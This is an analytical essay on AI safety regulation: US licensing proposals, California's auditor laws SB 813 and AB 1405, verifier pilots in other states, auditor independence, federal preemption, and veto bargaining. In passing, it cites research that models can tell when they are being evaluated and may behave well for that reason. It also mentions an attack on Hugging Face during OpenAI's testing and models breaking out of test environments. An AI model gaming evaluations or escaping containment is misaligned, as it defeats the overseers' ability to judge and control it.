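A shutdown power takes fewer people to run than a licensing office, because officials act only when something has gone wrong, but they have to hear about it in time. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face at all. A shutdown order also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, officials' last chance to stop it is before release.

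### Licensing proposals in Congress

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to take the licence away. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have had to accept audits, test models before release and report harmful incidents.

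In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not set a minimum score for the tests.

By June 2026, licensing proposals had shifted from models to auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a draft of the Great American AI Act released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety frameworks,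 and give it access to unredacted records. The Center could refer problems to the Attorney General. The committee mentions no power to refuse a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for that power the same month. He wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" and compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground. Under his proposal, models above a compute threshold would undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought the right design was "not obvious". By September 2026 the Senate draft included a similar power, according to press coverage.

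Congress has passed none of these proposals. One obstacle is that many lawmakers and companies will accept federal rules only if they override state ones, and others refuse that trade. The House draft appears to be the one that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The White House also prefers a lighter approach. In late September, company executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The proposals also differ on who should do the work, which was first assigned to a new independent body, then to the Department of Energy, and then to an existing standards centre. Each change made the plan cheaper to set up and left the government less to decide, but the plan still did not win a majority.

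### California recognises auditors before requiring audits

California started by considering who should do the auditing. SB 53 was one of several bills that lost an audit requirement in the Legislature, and by July 2026 the state had not enacted one. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that legislators were interested in audits but had no way to decide who was fit to conduct them. They quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

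Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that respond to this complaint. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must disclose their procedures, keep their records for ten years and refuse to check systems they designed. They may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the past 12 months. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry, after giving them notice and a chance to respond.

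SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, adds a higher grade of auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The Government Operations Agency designates these auditors as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods and measurements to use. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria and the procedure for removing a designation, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Newsom has since ordered faster implementation of both laws.

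Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. SB 813 explicitly does not require a company to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the registry as preparation in case later laws require audits. A chatbot law that Newsom signed the next day already requires independent child safety audits.

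The state will also learn little from a voluntary audit. Under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the client. Under SB 813 a verification organisation sends the state and the Legislature an annual report on its own methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include its findings. Neither law would require an organisation that judged a model dangerous to tell an official.

AB 1405 also lost a safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

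### SB 813's vanishing protection from lawsuits

An early version of SB 813, dated March 26, 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. In return, if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence to the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

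The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software into its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Committee staff also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an advocacy group called Fathom, had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

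McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. This was a large concession. Anyone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption would have given developers little extra protection.

A later rewrite removed the presumption and had a new state commission choose the verifiers, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By June 2026 the bill also required the commission to publish two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for systems that went well beyond it. The final law includes neither the commission nor its two sets of standards. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

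The revision of SB 813 therefore removed the reward for companies without adding an obligation. This is clearly better for injured people than the first draft, but it improves safety less, because a developer with a weak product now has no particular reason to submit it for inspection.

### Connecticut and Virginia

Two other states acted on verification before California did. Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in SB 5 on May 27, 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026), and its legislature passed similar language in a second bill, HB 5222. Verifiers apply to the Department of Consumer Protection with their own definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure it and a target. The department can approve up to five and signs an agreement with each, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026).

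Virginia's bill began as the strongest of the three. A version from January 2026, Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), would have required every verifier to hold a licence from the state's information technology agency. The agency would have had to revoke the licence if a product the verifier approved caused material harm of the kind verification was supposed to prevent. Verifiers would have reported serious risks they noticed, even outside their remit, and the state would have published redacted reports. Developers could still have chosen not to take part. On February 4 a finance committee replaced this version with a study, and the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) contains only the study. The study, due on November 1, 2026, has to consider both the feasibility and the cost of a verification scheme.

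| | California | Connecticut | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law creates | Designation of expert auditors, plus a registry | A pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 | A study |
| Who recognises verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody yet |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | No |
| What the state receives | Verifiers' methods, governance and funding | Data and an annual report, sent to the attorney general | Recommendations |
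| Effect in lawsuits | Relevant but not conclusive | Usable in private injury suits about the verified risk | None |

Fathom, which also promoted the Connecticut law, presents the last row as the reason a company would volunteer, since verification brings a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in court. Connecticut sensibly bars a company from using its verification against the state, or in any case where it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. But courts can generally consider a company's safety practices without a special statute, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed SB 813's first draft. The legal benefit may therefore not attract many companies, especially those with the most to hide. Connecticut has to evaluate participation by the end of 2028, which should show whether the incentive works.

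### Who the auditors depend on

An audit is useful only if the auditor can report bad news without losing business. SB 813 lets a verifier take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. But the company can still switch to a more lenient verifier the next year.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in the ordinary system systematically reported emissions just below the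 legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay. Audits of AI models are also harder to check, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a second inspector can re-measure a chimney's emissions. Still, the experiment strongly supports having officials assign auditors, which Newsom's panel asked California to consider in November 2026.

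Auditors can depend on AI companies without being paid by them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, which could otherwise stop working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reported. This is one person's testimony, but it went against his organisation's interest in looking independent. The limits METR accepted on its review of the Hugging Face attack fit his description.

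The newest voluntary agreements give evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

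| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, evaluators publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI may request it |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Resident examiners at large American banks work for federal regulators, and the banks cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, which seems to fall short of its own June policy proposal. The proposal said that evaluators should see unredacted risk reports and should generally be free to publish their concerns as long as they protect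 confidential information.

These agreements are better than testing a finished model from outside, and legislators may learn from them what access an auditor needs. But a company that is hiding something serious can decline to sign one. Illinois has started to address this problem by requiring large developers to commission annual audits.

### Capture, delay and immature tests

Regulators can come to depend on the companies they supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei proposed as a model, let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which protected later passengers after the approval process had failed. This is a good reason for a state to have both the power to approve and the power to stop. Regulatory capture is also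 easier to resist when auditors publish their findings, because other experts can see what the regulator decided to ignore.

The objection that reviews cause delay is harder to answer. After Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992 and hire more reviewers, the typical approval time for a standard drug fell from 27 months to 14, but a frontier model may be obsolete in less than 14 months. People can also die if a delay keeps a useful medical or security tool from them. One remedy is to approve a model automatically unless the agency objects by a short deadline. Kelsey worked under such a rule, with a 60-day deadline that she repeatedly restarted by telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. This rule would suit AI better than an open-ended review if the agency had enough staff to object in time.

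Altman's 2023 licensing proposal raised the suspicion that large companies want licences to keep out small ones. A threshold that exempts small developers can limit that effect. A $2 million annual audit would cost any developer subject to SB 53's main duties at most 0.4% of its revenue. But a revenue threshold would let a small company release a dangerous model without review, while a threshold based only on computing power could burden a nonprofit that gives its model away. No threshold avoids both problems, so legislators who require approval before release have to choose which one to accept.

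The Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813's proposed commission because "No seven individuals can reasonably be expected" to know enough about every use of AI. Committee staff suggested giving the commission more staff or having it rely on specialist working groups. The final law kept the working groups but dropped the commission and its duty to write standards. A government can hire people with the necessary expertise if it pays for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no power to block their release, has had a budget of around £66 million a year, many times what California expected to spend on registering auditors.

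The best argument against requiring approval now is that safety tests are immature. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A reviewer who treated a passed test as proof of safety could give the public the same false sense of security that Newsom feared from SB 1047.

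A failed safety test is much more informative than a passed one. If evaluators get a model to produce a workable plan for a biological weapon, or watch it break out of its test environment, officials can conclude that its release should wait, even without a mature science of AI safety. A state could therefore begin by requiring tests and giving officials the power to block or withdraw a model after a specific dangerous finding, without certifying that any other model is safe. This would demand less of officials than full licensing, and it would have made the summer's attack on Hugging Face a matter for the state as soon as an evaluator learned of it.

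## The case against state safety mandates

Opponents of state mandates think state legislatures should not tell AI companies how to build or release models, whether through licences, liability or published safety plans. Most accept that AI can do harm, but they want the law to deal with people who use it harmfully. If developers need rules too, many want a single national set. In their view, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 stopped a bad law, and a successor bill improves on that bill mainly by requiring less.

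### Regulate the use, not the model

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who campaigned against SB 1047, compared an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Lawmakers regulate dialysis machines strictly and blenders lightly, and do not ask the motor's maker to guarantee that nobody will build a bomb. A rule for the model has to be strict enough for its worst use, which makes it too strict for nearly all others. If lawmakers regulate uses instead, officials who already understand medicine, lending or aviation can write the rules.

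After the veto of SB 1047, CalChamber (2024), the state's largest business lobby, said that "many of the worst cases are already prohibited by law" and asked for better enforcement of those laws. It also wanted any new state policy to conform to national standards. Eight California Democrats in the US House had asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Zoe Lofgren, who led them, objected that it relied on technical guidance that did not yet exist. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

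The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, has since used Newsom's veto message to criticise an order he issued in 2026. The order told state agencies to draw up certifications for companies that sell AI to the state, on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". R Street objected that the order defined none of these terms and applied the same standard to a tool for summarising meeting notes as to one for predictive policing. The complaint about undefined terms is fair, but the order is a weak example of a mandate because a company can decline to sell to the state.

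The argument for regulating uses works well for hiring software or medical tools, where a known business uses the model for a known purpose, but badly for the harms SB 1047 covered. Someone planning a biological attack already faces life in prison, so a second law against the same act adds little. But the model's developer, unlike a motor maker, can refuse to help.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder still to fit into the argument, because OpenAI was only testing its models and no customer had used them. Opponents can answer that existing law covered the incident. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. The lawsuit may compensate someone, but it could only begin after the attack.

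### Fifty rulebooks

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Opponents often quote totals like this, but most bills never become law. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of about 100 laws adopted by 38 states that year, or roughly one for every twelve bills.

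A hundred laws a year can still be a problem for a small company. Suppose a startup with $10 million in revenue sells a chatbot in every state and pays $150,000 to understand and comply with one state's law. If all fifty states pass unrelated laws, it pays $7.5 million, or three-quarters of its revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays the same $7.5 million, which is less than 0.1% of its revenue. If the other 49 states copy the first law, and checking each copy costs $5,000, the startup pays only $395,000. The figures are invented, but they show that the burden depends much more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are.

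On that measure, frontier safety laws have done fairly well so far. Transformer described Hochul's changes to New York's RAISE Act in a headline as an attempt to turn it "into an SB 53". New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident and California normally allows 15 days, but a company can comply with both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours. Illinois has added annual audits, which cost more, though one audit could serve several states if they agreed on what it should cover. Copying stops helping only when states impose incompatible requirements, and the three frontier laws do not appear to do that.

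Opponents also argue that state mandates are undemocratic. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so a California law on how to train a model shapes the product that people in Ohio receive, even though they cannot vote against the legislators who wrote it. If every state gets the same model, comparing states also reveals little about the law's effects. The democratic objection is a better argument for federal law than the cost of paperwork, but courts have not accepted it in other industries. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Ohioans are also represented in Congress, which can override California's law by passing a statute.

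### Estimates of what compliance costs

Opponents have seldom estimated what SB 1047 or SB 53 would cost a developer. The figures cited in the wider debate come from privacy law and from Europe.

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold, 2022) estimated that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, of which small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion. It estimated the cost of a law like California's, including indirect costs such as less effective advertising, and extended it across the country, so the total depends on nearly every state passing a demanding law. About twenty states have since passed comprehensive privacy laws, most of them following a lighter common template. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the estimate, receives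 some of its funding from technology companies.

The European figure appears in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Benjamin Mueller, 2021), from a think tank affiliated with the same foundation. The paper estimated that the Act would cost a small firm with one high-risk AI system up to €400,000. Mueller took unit costs from a study for the European Commission and assumed that the firm would have to build a quality management system from scratch. Researchers who worked on that study replied that many firms already have one, and that most AI systems are not high-risk.

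Neither estimate is very relevant to SB 53. Europe's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so Mueller was estimating the cost of regulating uses, which opponents of SB 1047 say they prefer. The startup in the example above is far too small for SB 53's main duties to apply to it.

The mandates could harm small firms and researchers only indirectly, if large companies stopped releasing the free models those groups build on. That was a reasonable fear about SB 1047's duty of care, but SB 53's publication rules seem unlikely to have the same effect.

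### What opponents make of SB 53

Some opponents of SB 1047 found its successor, SB 53, acceptable. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who criticised the first bill and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in August 2025 that SB 53's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. OpenAI asked Newsom that month to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to equivalent federal or European commitments. It got a small part of this, since SB 53 lets California accept a federal substitute for the bill's incident reports.

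When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it contained thoughtful provisions for startups, but that its biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead in regulating a national market. Wiener's narrower bill did not win over the firm's allies. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many industry backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, despised him for both bills.

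McCune's prediction was right. New York copied SB 53's text, Illinois went further, and in November 2026 Newsom announced work on mandatory standards. The bill's supporters had said openly that they wanted stricter rules later, so a company that accepted the law as a final settlement was mistaken. Whether the expansion is bad depends on what the new rules require.

The remaining objection is that SB 53 imposes needless costs. If large developers already published most of what the law requires, compliance costs them little but also brings little benefit. The law's first eleven months suggest that opponents have a point. The best reply is still Anthropic's argument that a legal duty keeps companies publishing when competition gives them a reason to stop.

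### Federal rules, or none

"Leave it to Washington" can mean a stricter law than SB 53 or no law at all.

Representative Jay Obernolte belongs to the first group. His June 2026 draft with Lori Trahan would have turned leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the draft would have let courts issue injunctions against developers that broke the rules and let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

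According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat willing to override state laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also followed Illinois's passage of a frontier safety bill. State laws may therefore be part of the reason Congress is drafting a bill.

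The second group wants Congress to restrain the states while adding few or no rules of its own. In 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period" during which states could not pass new AI laws. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, accused political donors of "pushing for nothing to happen". Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* interpreted this as a reference to donors to the Leading the Future network, who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network says it wants a national framework. A fair test of anyone who says this is whether they would reject an override of state law that imposed no duties on developers.

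In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to attach another version to the annual defence bill that December but failed.

### Overriding state law without Congress

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can do this expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, usually because a company could not obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A federal agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and a president cannot do it by executive order.

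President Trump tried to get around this by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order had two main tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

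KQED reported that the order exempts laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the statute that the administration would ask Congress to pass, and do not bind the task force. They also do not mention catastrophic risk, so they do not cover SB 53. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is the most likely basis for a challenge to SB 53.

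| Date | Federal measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | No court ruling |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Recommendation only |
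| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year ban on laws about model development | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal | Treats conflicting state laws as preempted | Proposal, not a binding rule |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties on developers in three areas | Not passed; under revision |

The lawsuits have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal came seven weeks later and still named the old law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Elsewhere, Trump's order has not deterred many legislators. Six months after he signed it, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more.

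The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, is the most serious attempt at a statute. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general law, protections for minors, or rules for the people and companies that use AI. California could therefore still sue OpenAI for a public nuisance, but it could not restore the annual audit that was cut from SB 53 in September 2025. Obernolte said the act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

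The obvious reply is that Congress has not acted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A state that had waited for a federal law since the SB 1047 veto would have had no frontier safety law for more than two years. This reply defeats the argument for waiting, but not the argument that one good national law would be better than fifty state laws.

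### The September accord and the new Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump chose self-regulation, signing a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported that it had no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

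The accord weakens the industry's argument that AI auditing barely exists. Opponents had helped remove the audit requirement from SB 53 a year before the accord, and trade groups were still making this argument in 2026. If these companies can find an external auditor at the president's request, they could have found one to comply with a California law. The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

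Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, so they will write the federal law once they take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the elections, Hashim (2026) expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass within months, with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Trahan's November 19 outline proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stands if it protects people more than the federal one. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she argues that her party cannot wait until 2028.

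Passage within months looks optimistic. Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven, along with 29 House Republicans, to override a presidential veto. Trump can therefore probably block any bill he dislikes, but that would leave every state law in place. Opponents who want no rules would then face more state legislation, while those who want a single national standard may have to accept one that states can exceed.

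## Why provisions drop out

Opponents of state mandates think SB 53 improved on SB 1047 by requiring less, while supporters of liability and audits think it lost the parts that would have protected people. Legislators in other states who are deciding what to copy also need to know why California dropped those parts. If it dropped audits because someone had found that they do not work, other states should probably leave them out, but if it did so to win one governor's signature, a state with a different governor has no reason to follow.

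### Learning, bargaining and pressure

Political scientists who study policy learning think governments change course partly because they learn what works. In *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992), Peter May distinguished learning about policy tools from learning about politics, such as how to get a bill passed. He warned that a policy change does not prove that anyone learned anything, because governments also copy each other without knowing why a policy succeeded. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), Peter Hall studied British economic policy from 1970 to 1989 and distinguished changing a tool's setting, such as an interest rate, from changing the tool itself or the goal.

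In Hall's terms, cutting a fine from $10 million to $1 million changes a policy tool's setting, while replacing a duty of care with a duty to publish changes the tool itself. He thought governments change tools in response to experience with the old ones. If California did this, someone should have had evidence that audits, shutdown duties or a duty of care had failed somewhere, and the provisions with the worst records should have been the ones dropped.

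Charles Cameron, who studies the American presidency, treats a veto as a move in a negotiation. Legislators do not know exactly what the executive will sign, so they pass a bill and see how he responds. On this view, they remove the provisions the governor dislikes, whether or not those provisions would have worked, and stop cutting once he is willing to sign. May would call this political learning.

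The remaining explanation is pressure from organised interests. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who would each gain a little. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, counted only five companies subject to SB 53, with a combined value of nearly $5.7 trillion. If pressure explains the deletions, the provisions that burden such firms most should be dropped first, and those that burden them little should survive.

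These explanations overlap, because a governor may dislike a provision after companies have persuaded him to. When a deletion pleased both the governor and the companies, it is therefore hard to tell which of them mattered. Cases in which the evidence, the governor and the companies did not all support the same outcome are more informative.

### A bargaining model from 0 to 10

The standard model of veto bargaining, set out in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004), places every possible law on a single line. Suppose the line measures strictness from 0 to 10, current law is at 0, and the legislature wants 8. The governor signs any bill that is at least as close to his own ideal as current law is. The legislature cannot override him, which is realistic for California.

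If the governor's ideal is 4.5, he will sign any bill up to 9, because 9 and 0 are both 4.5 points from what he wants. If his ideal is 3, he will sign nothing above 6.

| Governor's ideal | Strictest bill he signs | Distance from 0 | Distance from 6 | Distance from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In this model, vetoes happen because legislators are unsure of the governor's ideal. If they knew it, they would pass 8 if it were 4.5 and 6 if it were 3, and he would sign. Suppose they think his ideal is probably 4.5, so they pass 8, and he vetoes it. They then infer that his ideal is 3 and pass 6 the next year, which he signs.

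Passing 8 first is risky. If legislators had only one chance, a veto would leave them with 0, which is 8 points from what they want, while passing 6 would leave them 2 points short for certain. They should try 8 only if the chance that the governor's ideal is 3 is below one in four (2 divided by 8). A possible second attempt makes trying 8 more attractive. If they have an even chance of passing 6 after a veto, a veto leaves them 5 points short on average, and they should try 8 whenever the chance that the governor's ideal is 3 is below two in five (2 divided by 5).

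### Why a governor might veto a bill he likes

A governor whose ideal is 4.5 prefers a bill at 8 to current law at 0, but he prefers a bill at 6 to the one at 8. If he signs the bill at 8, he ends up 3.5 points from his ideal. If he vetoes it and the legislature returns with 6, he is only 1.5 points away, a gain of 2 points. If no second bill comes, he is left with current law, which is 1 point worse than signing. A veto therefore leaves him better off on average if the risk that no second bill comes is below two in three.

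That calculation assumes that legislators treat the veto as a sincere rejection of the bill. Suppose instead that they see only a one-in-ten chance that the governor is at 3, and know that a governor at 4.5 would always veto 8 the first time it passed. They would then learn nothing about the governor's position from the veto, so in a final round they would pass 8 again, and a governor at 4.5 would sign it.

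An occasional bluff can work. If 10 of 100 governors are at 3 and 90 are at 4.5, and a third of those at 4.5 veto a bill they would accept, legislators see 40 vetoes, 10 of them from governors at 3. When one in four vetoes comes from a governor at 3, passing 6 becomes as good a choice for legislators as passing 8.

The governor's signature on SB 53 therefore doesn't show whether he would have rejected anything stricter or would eventually have accepted something close to SB 1047. The model also places bills on a single line from lax to strict, though a real bill has dozens of provisions. It predicts how much strictness legislators will give up, but not which provisions they will drop. Cameron and McCarty wrote that using a single line matters little except in models where one side signals its preferences to the other, which is the kind of model that bluffing requires.

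### What happened to bills that presidents vetoed

Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counted 434 vetoes by American presidents between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20% of very important bills when the other party controlled Congress. A veto usually killed a minor bill, while Congress rewrote and passed some of the major ones again. Congress made concessions in 80% of the bills it passed again, according to adambrown.info's summary of Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000).

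Veto threats also get provisions removed. In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell examined every bill that a president threatened to veto and that passed between 1985 and 2016. The threats kept out about half of the targeted provisions. Similar provisions that drew no threat dropped out at a far lower rate.

These findings are good evidence that vetoes and threats produce concessions, though the 80% figure counts even small ones. The findings apply less well to California. Cameron found that presidents rarely vetoed bills when their own party controlled Congress, while Newsom has vetoed about 14% of the bills he has received from a legislature his own party controls.

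Other researchers doubt that legislators are often surprised. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour compared Cameron's theory with the idea that Congress knowingly passes bills the president will reject, to make him look extreme. Cameron and McCarty reported that news coverage had predicted most of the vetoes Gilmour studied, which he took as support for this "blame game" explanation. That motive fits SB 1047 badly, because Wiener had little to gain from embarrassing a governor of his own party. Still, the veto was not a complete surprise. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted it in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, saying Newsom regarded the industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

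### Newsom's objections and SB 53's deletions

If Wiener rewrote SB 1047 to answer the veto message, the provisions he dropped should match Newsom's objections. The table lists each objection, what SB 53 did about it, and which of the eight dropped provisions the objection could explain.

| Objection in the veto message | What SB 53 did | Deletions it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out models by size and cost, and misses dangerous small ones | Kept the compute threshold, removed the cost test and added a revenue test | None |
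| Ignores whether a system is used in a high-risk setting | Nothing | None |
| Applies strict standards even to basic functions | Reduced the duties for every function | Duty of care, release ban, shutdown capability, audit and signed statement, all indirectly |
| Is not based on evidence | Drew on the expert group's report and required new reports to the state | Only provisions that the experts found wanting |
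| Must keep pace with the technology | Left changes of scope to the Legislature | None |

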